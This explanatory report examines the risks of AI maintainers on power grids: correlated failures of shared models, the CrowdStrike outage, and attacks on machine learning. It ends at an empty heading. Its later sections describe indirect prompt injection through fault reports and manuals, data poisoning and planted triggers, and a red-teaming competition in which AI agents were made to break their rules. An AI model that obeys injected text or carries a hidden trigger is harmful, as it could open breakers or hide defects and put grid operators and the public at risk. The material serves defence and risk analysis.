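The figure of one bad repair in 200 is an assumption, and public statistics can't confirm it because they leave out the jobs that went well. They do cover how relays perform when they have to act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, tracks how often protection systems misoperate. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations for 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The number of misoperations was the lowest in five years.

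NERC attributes 43% of these misoperations to human performance. Incorrect settings account for 26%, and design errors and logic errors for 4% each. The other 9% are "as-left" errors, mistakes that crews leave behind after maintenance or construction. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees the grid in the mid-Atlantic and Great Lakes states, lists typical ones: test switches left open, wiring errors and settings placed in the wrong relay.

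Regional figures vary. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) covers the western grid, and Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) covers most of Texas.

| Reported by | Year | Misoperation rate | Share due to incorrect settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC (all regions) | 2024 | 5.6% | 26% |
| WECC | 2024 | 4.55% | 41% |
| ReliabilityFirst | 2024 | 7.22% | 17% |
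| Texas RE | 2025 | 6.0% | 25%, including logic and design errors |

The large differences in the last column may partly reflect how utilities classify causes. The Texas rate rose from 4.6% in 2024, and misoperations with no known cause were among those that increased. In its analysis of human errors, Texas RE keeps finding a lack of adequate error checking.

*NERC MISOPS*, a study of the reported data, found that most misoperations are needless trips. WECC notes that a failure to trip during a fault is rarer but generally more serious. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case similar to that of the hypothetical substation. Because of an as-left error, protection failed to disconnect a generator from the 345-kilovolt network during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. The event scored 0.94 on a scale of risk to the grid that runs up to 1.0.

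Few misoperations lead to a blackout. NERC found that the bulk power system as a whole continued to perform reliably in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). But misoperations often make an existing problem worse. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved at least one misoperation.

A faulty repair can also disable a control room. In one case from NERC's report, a company replaced a failed GPS clock, configured the time signal incorrectly and lost all ability to monitor and control its part of the grid.

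These figures probably understate how many faults people leave behind, because a hidden fault enters the statistics only after something exposes it. Machines might avoid some of these faults, since software can compare every relay setting with the approved value and check the position of every switch that reports one, without lapses in attention. But to show that an autonomous maintainer is safer, a utility would have to count the faults the machine leaves behind and compare them with a human crew's on similar jobs. The robots now in trials have not yet produced that evidence.

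### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began with a neglected hazard, an undetected equipment failure and a mistake during a repair.

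FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. Lines sag as they heat up under load, so a gap that is wide enough in the morning can close by the afternoon.

Computer problems began in FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14, and the alarm stopped working. To an operator, a failed alarm looks the same as a grid with no problems. The failure left operators unaware that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

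The repair mistake happened at MISO, the regional coordinator that might have warned FirstEnergy. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. The program couldn't do this for most of the time between 12:37 and 15:34, partly because of human error, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. The loss of a line in a neighbouring utility's area, again after contact with a tree, also contributed.

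The grid was still secure at 15:05. The Task Force calculated that the grid could then have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the line that was about to fail. It had this margin even though crews had taken four or five capacitor banks, which help support voltage, out of service for routine inspection.

When the first line failed, FirstEnergy's operators were supposed to prepare the grid for another loss within 30 minutes, but they did not know that a line was out. Two more lines failed within the hour, and the smaller lines that picked up their load began to fail as well. Soon after 16:10, the collapse spread across the Northeast within a couple of minutes.

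NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) places responsibility on people and organisations, including those who should have run an effective programme for keeping trees away from lines, and does not name the tree or the alarm program as a cause. Likewise, if a machine-learning model used for inspection misses a defect, investigators should ask who chose the model, who decided where it was good enough to use and who was checking its results.

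Machine inspection might well have prevented the first line failure, because a mapping drone can measure the distance between a tree and a line. It would not have helped with the alarm or the state estimator, because someone had to check that those were still running.

### Language-model agents on grid tasks

After the first line failed, FirstEnergy needed to know what to change so that the grid could survive the next loss. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent on a simulated version of this problem, using 39 cases in which the loss of equipment could push a grid past its limits. The agent repaired 17 cases and reduced total violations across all 39 by 52.3%.

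That would be a poor record for an agent acting alone, but the design limits the damage from a wrong answer. As in GridMind, a conventional solver does the calculations and a separate step checks the result, in this case against the grid's physical and operating limits. If the check fails, the agent tries again a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer. An operator can cope with a tool that often reports failure, as long as the check is reliable.

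Language models do much worse without an optimisation program. In a separate test on scheduling electric car charging, a language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as an agent that used one. Rojas and colleagues point out that a model's wording is equally confident whether its numbers are right or wrong, so an operator can't tell which they are without repeating the calculation.

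The check can also miss problems because it tests an answer against a model of the grid that may be out of date. Control rooms already face this problem. NERC counted ten events in 2024 in which operators lost their state estimator or their live N-1 check, up from six the year before. The main contributor was the modelling of neighbouring networks. An agent that relied on such a model could approve an outage that the real grid cannot withstand.

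### Which safeguards catch which errors

Isolation and tagging, the system of locks, tags and signed switching programs, mainly protects the crew. It catches an instruction to open the wrong breaker, an attempt to re-energise a line while people are working on it, and an earthing connection that someone forgot to remove. It does not check whether the repair was necessary or done well. In the hypothetical substation, the crew could have followed every isolation rule and still left the test switch open.

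Independent inspection is better at finding that sort of mistake. A second qualified person compares the finished work with the drawings and the work order, and can spot a loose wire, a wrong part, a switch in the wrong position or a setting that differs from the approved one. The inspection fails when both people rely on the same wrong information. If an engineer calculated a setting incorrectly, the relay will still match the paperwork. ReliabilityFirst's "incorrect settings" category includes mistakes in the settings that engineers issue, some of them caused by inaccurate models of the grid. Someone therefore has to check the calculation as well as the relay. For the same reason, a second copy of the model that did the work is not an independent inspector.

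Testing equipment before returning it to service can find hidden faults, but only in the parts that the test exercises. The technician in the example tested the relay but not the path from the relay to the breaker. A fuller test would simulate a fault and confirm that the breaker opens. Even that can miss an error, because technicians often have to restore switches and wiring afterward, so the last inspection should come after the last test. For the failed clock, NERC recommends verifying the date and time whenever anyone changes a time source.

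None of these safeguards checks the original diagnosis. The engineer who approved the work order could have compared the photograph with earlier ones or sent someone to look. The crew also had evidence against the diagnosis, because the supposedly leaking device they removed was dry. If they report this, the utility can measure its false-alarm rate and retrain the model. But if they only mark the job as complete, the records will show a defect successfully repaired, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

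Time pressure weakens all of these checks. ReliabilityFirst warns that utilities tend to re-energise equipment quickly after protection has operated, without a thorough diagnosis, so the same misoperation can happen again. An autonomous maintainer could help by collecting the relay's records and checking its settings within minutes of a trip. But a utility that judged the maintainer mainly on how fast it restored lines would encourage the same haste.

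## How one shared model can make many failures happen together

The missed crack and the open test switch each weakened one substation, and a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can usually survive trouble at one. But a utility is unlikely to train a separate inspection model for every site. If hundreds of sites depend on the same model, they can all end up with the same hidden fault and fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

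### A thousand substations

Suppose a utility has 1,000 substations, each with a 1% chance of an undetected fault. If the faults are independent, there will be 10 on average, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%.

Now suppose that the circuit breakers at all 1,000 sites have a gas seal that hardens with age, that one model inspects them all, and that there is a 1% chance the model cannot recognise a hardened seal. The average is still 10 faults (1% of 1,000), but the utility will have either none or 1,000.

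A hardened seal may hold until a very cold night, then leak, so that the breaker can no longer operate safely. If a cold snap hits 40 of the substations and the faults are independent, there is a 6% chance that two or more are faulty, and less than one chance in a billion that ten or more are. With the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 40 fail on the same night.

The shared model causes trouble less often, but more faults happen at once. That makes it the worse case, because harm on a grid grows much faster than the number of faults. If harm grew only in proportion, the two cases would be equally bad. Spare capacity absorbs one loss without affecting customers and may absorb two that are far apart, but N-1 planning doesn't cover 40 at once. Even the combined failures that California ISO tests involve only a few pieces of equipment in one place.

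In July 2024, a fault on a single 230-kilovolt line led customers' equipment to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, which grid operators had not anticipated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns that data centres and cryptocurrency mines can disconnect in large amounts even when protection systems clear a fault normally. According to NS Energy, planners had historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of so much demand.

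A good track record is also less reassuring when sites share a model. If a utility checks 1,000 independent substations and finds no hidden faults, it can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 0.3%. If the substations share one model, the same result amounts to a single trial, because a blind spot in that model would have affected all 1,000.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. A blind spot might cover only one manufacturer's seals, or only photographs taken in poor light.

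### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, because they often install two devices to do one job. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) reports that in hardware with such backups, common causes usually account for most failures of the whole system.

The usual way to estimate the risk is the beta-factor model. It is still the default in IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, which is the discipline of showing that a safety function fails rarely enough. The model divides each device's failures into those that happen separately and those that hit every device at once. The fraction that are shared is called β. If two devices each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is

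P ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The first term is the chance that both devices fail separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause disables both. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.000081 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.0011, or about eleven times the figure for independent devices. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the double failures, even though they cause only a tenth of each device's failures.

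| β | Chance that both fail (Q = 0.01) | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.568 | 0.0057 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Well-designed duplicate equipment typically has a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), and the value is higher when devices share an environment, a design or a maintenance crew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a case study of digital controls for nuclear power plants, gives a β of 0.568 for software when every channel runs the same software. The hardware's β was only 0.123. Both values are informed judgements, because they come from a scoring table rather than counts of real failures.

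With β at 0.1, adding a third device reduces the chance of total failure only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Making each device in the original pair twice as reliable roughly halves the chance, but would cut it to a quarter if failures were independent. Once β is more than a few per cent, money is usually better spent on reducing β than on adding devices or making each one more reliable.

The model also has an important limit for fleets. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* shows that different patterns of failure can have the same β for every pair of components but differ in how many components fail at once. So even if a utility knew exactly how often two substations share a fault, it would not know how often 500 share one.

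### Programs written by separate teams

One way to reduce β is to use different designs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

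Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they trusted.

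Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities didn't prevent this. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which causes errors in borderline cases. The programmers had worked separately, but they found the same part of the problem hard and made the same mistake.

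Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little work experience, and they accepted that N-version programming could still be useful. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The best reason to believe the result is that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus replicated it with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems, running 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had calculated the wrong kind of circle when checking whether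 three points fit inside one.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting the worst programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group failed 419. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a buyer who could identify one of those wouldn't have needed a vote.

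In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of 224 programming problems. Votes among three or five programs from different models achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

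### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

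More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining mistakes may be common to all good models. A utility that buys the two best models on the market may therefore be unable to rely on each to catch what the other misses.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so voting was less accurate than using that model alone.

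*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers numerical estimates, where errors can partly cancel out. The errors of different models had a correlation ρ of 0.591. N estimates with this correlation are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 were worth only 1.65, and even 1,000 would be worth less than 1.7.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 leading models from 21 providers. On open-ended mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong 2.3% of the time, but they were all wrong 5.2% of the time. Like the beta factor, statistics on pairs leave out some of the risk that matters most for a fleet.

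These tests all covered language, mathematics or general knowledge, while an inspection model mostly processes images. The closest evidence is probably *HiBug2* (2025), which looked for groups of images that vision models handle badly. Among four object detectors, which locate things in an image, the worst 10% of groups overlapped by 86%. Among three models that sorted images of bears by species, the overlap was 31%.

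The researchers think the detectors struggled with the same images because the images themselves were hard. If the same is true of insulators photographed in fog, changing suppliers won't help much, but taking a clearer photograph will. None of these models inspected power equipment, so a utility would have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on its own pictures.

Asking the same model twice is worse still. In one visual task in *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a second attempt by the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of its errors. That fraction is roughly equivalent to β, which is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed duplicate equipment. A different model was better at flagging errors.

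### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, a trusted maintenance tool disabled millions of computers at once. The tool was Falcon, security software that organisations install to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, its maker, CrowdStrike, sent Windows machines a small configuration file that made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

The file affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) describes how the outage disrupted air travel, hospitals, banks and government networks. Withdrawing the file didn't fix machines that had already crashed, so staff had to restart them by hand and delete it. It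 took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

The technical cause was a small mismatch in Falcon, where one part expected 21 inputs and another supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm until a file required the software to use the missing 21st input. A separate program had checked the file and passed it because that program was built on the same wrong assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

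CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that configuration files skipped this process because the company used them to respond quickly to new threats. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, which the company gives as one reason it trusted the next two.

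No learned model caused this outage, as the configuration files are separate from Falcon's AI components, but an autonomous maintenance system could easily have the same gap in its controls. A utility might test a new inspection model for months, yet send a revised prompt or a lower alarm threshold to every substation in one afternoon because nobody treats it as new software.

The outage did little to the grid. Stolworthy and colleagues write that it had no physical impact on any electric utility and affected office computing at only a few. Two large US grid operators, MISO and NYISO, reported normal operations that day, according to the American Public Power Association. It isn't clear whether utilities had good controls or were lucky. A NERC rule requires a process for testing this type of update on the more important grid systems, according to a post on Energy Central, though the post's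 writer had at first concluded that the rules deserved no credit. Either way, the grid avoided harm because such updates were kept away from its equipment, which is harder to do when the maintainer needs both updates and access to breakers.

### What a fleet of maintainers can share

Robots from several manufacturers, with different names and bodies, can still have a great deal in common.

- **The base model.** Suppliers often build a specialised model by giving extra training to a general one. Two competing inspection products may therefore start from the same model and inherit the same blind spot.
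- **The training data.** Defect photographs are scarce, so separate suppliers may use the same public collection. If a label in it is wrong, each of their models can learn the mistake.
- **The update.** One file can change the behaviour of every machine within minutes, as happened with CrowdStrike.
- **The cloud provider.** If many utilities depend on a few online services, as GridMind mostly does for its language models, one outage can stop all their maintainers at once. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point to several large cloud outages as evidence of this risk.
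- **The sensor feed.** Two different models that read the same faulty thermometer will both get the temperature wrong.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how much a shared input can matter. Groups of nine agents had to divide requests between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another, each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers.

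One of the models they tested sent almost the same share of requests to A whether the agents saw the same number (160 of 216) or different ones (158 of 216). But when every agent saw the same number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everything to A and finished only six jobs each, and the other seven groups did worse. With different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs. A test that measured only the agents' average behaviour would not have shown this difference.

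Human crews' errors aren't independent either. Crews learn from the same manuals, and an engineer's wrong setting can reach many relays. But a misunderstanding usually spreads slowly among people, and some of them will have learned the job elsewhere, while copies of a model lack that variety. A fair comparison would account for correlated errors in both humans and models, but the public statistics on relay failures don't show how strongly human errors cluster.

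### Staggered updates

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing configuration files in stages, first to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. If a utility with 1,000 substations released updates in stages this way and began with 10, an update that crashed the maintainer would affect 1% of the substations.

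Trying a new version at a few sites first works well for faults that appear quickly, but it is much less useful for finding rare problems that the model fails to detect. Suppose a new version of an inspection model can't recognise a type of crack that appears at each substation about once in 50 years. If 10 substations try the new version for a month, there is less than a 2% chance that such a crack appears at any of them. With 100 substations and three months, the chance is about 39%, and someone would still have to find the crack by other means.

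Utilities can partly make up for this by testing every new version on stored photographs of known defects before releasing it. The test takes few resources and would show whether retraining had made the model miss defects that the old version detected, but it can't reveal a weakness on a kind of defect that nobody has photographed.

If an update corrects a dangerous error, however, releasing it in stages leaves the last group of substations with that error for months. For urgent security fixes, a utility might reasonably shorten each stage to a few hours, which is still long enough to notice a crash. Staging also limits how many substations receive an update that someone has tampered with, provided the damage appears before the last stage.

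### Different suppliers

A utility with two suppliers can split the substations evenly between them or have both suppliers' models inspect every substation.

Dividing 1,000 substations equally between two different models limits the size of a disaster but doesn't lower the average number of faults. If each model has a 1% chance of a blind spot and the two are independent, the chance that at least one has it is about 2%, but it usually affects 500 substations instead of 1,000. This helps if the grid could survive losing 500 substations. If that loss would cause the same blackout as losing all 1,000, the split makes the blackout about twice as likely, so operators should mix the two models within each region to leave some equipment there unaffected.

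Using both models everywhere can also reduce the average number of substations where a fault is missed. If their errors were independent, that average would fall from 10 of the 1,000 substations to 0.1. It would be about 1 with β at 0.1 and about 6 with β at 0.6. There seems to be no public measurement of β for competing power-line inspection models, so a supplier's claim about the benefit of a second model could be wrong by a large factor.

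The second model also raises its own false alarms. In the earlier example, one model wrongly flagged 199 of 9,950 sound parts. Two such models with independent false alarms would together flag about 394. The utility also has to pay for two products and train its staff on both.

The number of suppliers is a poor guide to whether models will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead measures how well the text of two models' answers compresses together, because answers with more structure in common compress better as a pair. Across 38 models, pairs that were more different by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups,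 a useful gain that still left most of the errors.

There is also a reasonable case for using one model everywhere, because engineers can study it more closely and fix a blind spot at every site with one correction. This case is strongest when one model is clearly better than its rivals, as in the test on Colombian law. But it assumes that someone finds the blind spot before a cold snap exposes it, so a utility with a single model needs some other way to find its errors.

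### Several agents instead of one

Another possible remedy is to give each region or job its own agent, so that no single agent's mistake affects everything, but this can lead to much worse results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team of agents serving one person each. The people had different goals but drew on a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could send each other messages.

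In the computing-budget setting, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result on average, while teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30%. Larger teams were often passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The gap between single agents and teams was smaller when agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. There, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 92% and teams achieved 81%.

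Maintenance crews also compete for the grid's shared spare capacity. In the earlier three-line example, two agents might each request an outage on a different line without noticing the conflict, whereas a single scheduler would see both requests.

Paliskara and colleagues recovered much of the loss by changing how the teams worked. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results in the computing-budget setting. In the clinic setting, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. So separate agents can work well, but they need a common leader or common rules, and an error in either affects every agent.

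The results don't transfer perfectly to a utility, whose agents would presumably share a goal. The experiment also compared teams of copies with one copy, so it measured the drawbacks of separating agents but not the benefits of using different models. For now, it seems sensible to use different models for inspection, where a second opinion is useful, and to keep a single schedule for outages, with conventional software checking it against the grid's limits.

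### Independent readings

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that an agent and its automatic checker can agree and both be wrong when they rely on the same data. It also found that independent readings help, but lead to some safe requests being rejected. For an inspection model, an independent reading might come from a gas-pressure gauge instead of a second photograph. The gauge can catch an error that every camera-based model would make. But gauges cost money to install at 1,000 substations, and they fail too. If they all come from one batch, a shared defect could make many of them fail together.

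A cheaper option is to send a person to a random sample of sites without showing them the model's answers. This is an inefficient way to find scattered faults. If 1% of substations have one, an inspector would visit about 100 substations for each fault found. But random visits quickly reveal a widespread fault that the model misses. If the hardened seals are at all 1,000 substations, a competent inspector will find one on the first visit. If they are at 30% of the substations, ten visits have a 97% chance of including at least one.

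The sample has to be random, not drawn from the sites that the model flags. The inspector also has to know what a hardened seal looks like, and may not if they learned from the same photographs as the model.

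## How attackers could exploit an autonomous maintainer

An inspection model that misses hardened seals might do no harm for years, because nobody chooses when the seals fail. An attacker who knew about this blind spot could wait to exploit it until the coldest night, or until a day when crews had already taken lines out for repair.

Failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate harm, because an attacker may be able to choose which components fail. Suppose a grid has 1,000 major components and would black out if it lost both components in any of 50 particular pairs. There are about 500,000 possible pairs, so two random failures would cause a blackout about one time in 10,000. An attacker with good information could pick one of the 50 pairs every time.

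### Attacks on machine learning

An autonomous maintainer runs on ordinary computers, so an attacker can exploit it with a stolen password and no knowledge of machine learning. Machine-learning systems also have specific weaknesses, which NIST classifies in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). The main classes are below, with examples of how each could affect a maintainer.

| Attack | What the attacker influences | Possible result |
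|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | A cracked insulator passes inspection |
| Poisoning | The training data or the model itself | The model learns to overlook one kind of defect |
| Privacy attack | Only the questions put to the model | The answers reveal confidential details of the grid |
| Direct prompting | The instructions a user types | A language model breaks its owner's rules |
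| Indirect prompt injection | Material a language model reads as it works | The model obeys text in a document |

NIST also sorts attacks by their goal. An attacker may want to stop the system from working, make its results wrong, extract information or, with a generative model, get it to do something its owner forbids. For a grid, wrong results are probably worse than none. A utility notices when its inspection software stops working and can send a crew, but it may keep trusting software that has started to miss cracks.

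### What a maintainer sees and reads

An attacker who can change a maintainer's sensor data can make it request a needless outage or approve a failing part. Conventional control rooms and their state estimators are vulnerable in the same way. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that in many industrial incidents defenders concentrated on the controllers and overlooked the systems operators use to monitor the process.

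State estimators are partly protected because the power entering and leaving each point must balance, so one false reading tends to stand out. A photograph of an insulator has no such check, and a learned system is also open to evasion, in which a change that a person would ignore alters the model's answer. However, the attacker usually has to get near the equipment or into the camera's data stream, and someone beside a high-voltage line can do damage in simpler ways. A central store of images from many sites needs more protection than any one camera.

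Documents are a more serious problem because language models have no firm boundary between information and instructions, which is why prompt injection works. Conventional software stores a comment on a form as text, but a language model may act on it, much as a person may be fooled by a forged work order. A maintenance agent may read fault reports, manuals and contractors' notes, some of them written by people outside the utility. An attacker who takes control of the agent this way can do whatever it has permission to do, from giving bad advice to opening breakers.

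The best public evidence on how often such attacks succeed comes from a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. Attackers can retry, however, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Newer models may well resist better, but if one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

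A utility could reduce this risk by watching for repeated attempts. It could also split the work so that the model reading outside documents can only fill in a fixed form, with fields such as the equipment number and the suspected defect. Conventional software would check the form before anything else acted on it. A planted instruction could still produce a false entry, but it couldn't directly produce a command to a breaker.

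### What suppliers can change

An update that attackers have tampered with could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Conventional software already has this weakness. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers had installed the update.

Attackers can also poison a learned system's training data. Engineers can read a program's code to look for a hidden rule, but they can't yet reliably do the same with a model's millions or billions of numbers. Testing may also miss the rule if the model misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears.

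Attackers may need little material to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models write nonsense, so the experiment doesn't show that planting a subtler fault is as easy. The result is still a reason to worry about the public photographs that competing inspection models may share as training data.

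Attackers can also get in through suppliers, which log in remotely to maintain the equipment they sell. Engineering firms and equipment vendors often have trusted access and detailed documentation for many sites, and the SANS Institute warns that compromising one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of operators. An autonomous maintainer would probably increase this risk, because one that depends on its supplier's cloud may stay connected all day, while a human technician logs out after each job.

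The supplier would also hold much of the information an attacker needs. CISA warns that centralising operational data can help attackers target damage more precisely. A maintainer needs drawings, relay settings and a fault history to do its job well, so an intruder who took it over could gain both access to the equipment and an explanation of how it works.

### The link to the robot

Power-line robots need a communications link for commands, video and emergency stops. An attacker who blocks the link could leave a robot stuck mid-job, and one who takes over the link could move the robot's arms near live conductors. Utilities already face this kind of risk with remotely controlled switches and substation radios. There seems to be no public account of an attack on a power-line robot's communications, so it is hard to judge how well current robots would withstand one.

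A robot that can finish its job or retreat safely without a signal is less vulnerable to jamming. But if it can keep working after losing contact, an operator who sees it doing something dangerous may be unable to stop it. It is safer for a robot that loses contact to move away from the conductors and wait, even though this lets an attacker delay repairs by jamming its signal.

Of these routes, documents and suppliers seem the most worrying, because outsiders can use both from a distance and because one successful attack can affect many sites.

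### Past attacks on energy systems

Attackers have already abused the channels that people use to control, maintain and protect energy equipment. None of the four best-known cases involved an autonomous maintainer.

In December 2015, intruders used remote access to open breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to a 2016 US government alert. The breakers worked normally, and the commands came through the companies' own control software.

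A year later, malicious software cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour by sending commands to equipment at a transmission substation. Joe Slowik of the industrial security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, so that equipment might be damaged when crews restored power. That attempt failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers meant the repair itself to cause a much longer outage.

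In the Triton attack of 2017, attackers gained access to a safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system's only purpose was to prevent disasters by shutting the plant down when pressure or temperature became dangerous. The intrusion caused it to stop the plant, apparently by accident. Nobody was hurt, and investigators then found the malicious software.

The most recent case was in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers during severe winter weather. The attack damaged control equipment and wiped data. Electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026). But the grid operator could no longer monitor or control the renewable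 sites as intended, according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop.

Investigators took months to establish the full extent of the attack. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, revealed that the attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant the previous December, entering through a private communications link, a route the team had not seen before. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attribute the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

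These cases are good evidence that attackers will use maintenance and safety channels, but much weaker evidence that this can cause a long blackout, because the two Ukrainian outages lasted hours and the Polish attack caused no outage.

Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason few attacks on industrial organisations reach machinery. Kaspersky's review of roughly forty such attacks in the second quarter of 2026 found mostly ordinary crime, such as phishing and ransomware. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) concludes that the few attacks that reached machinery differed from the rest in how well the intruder understood it. One intruder with that understanding destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

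### How capable AI is as an attacker

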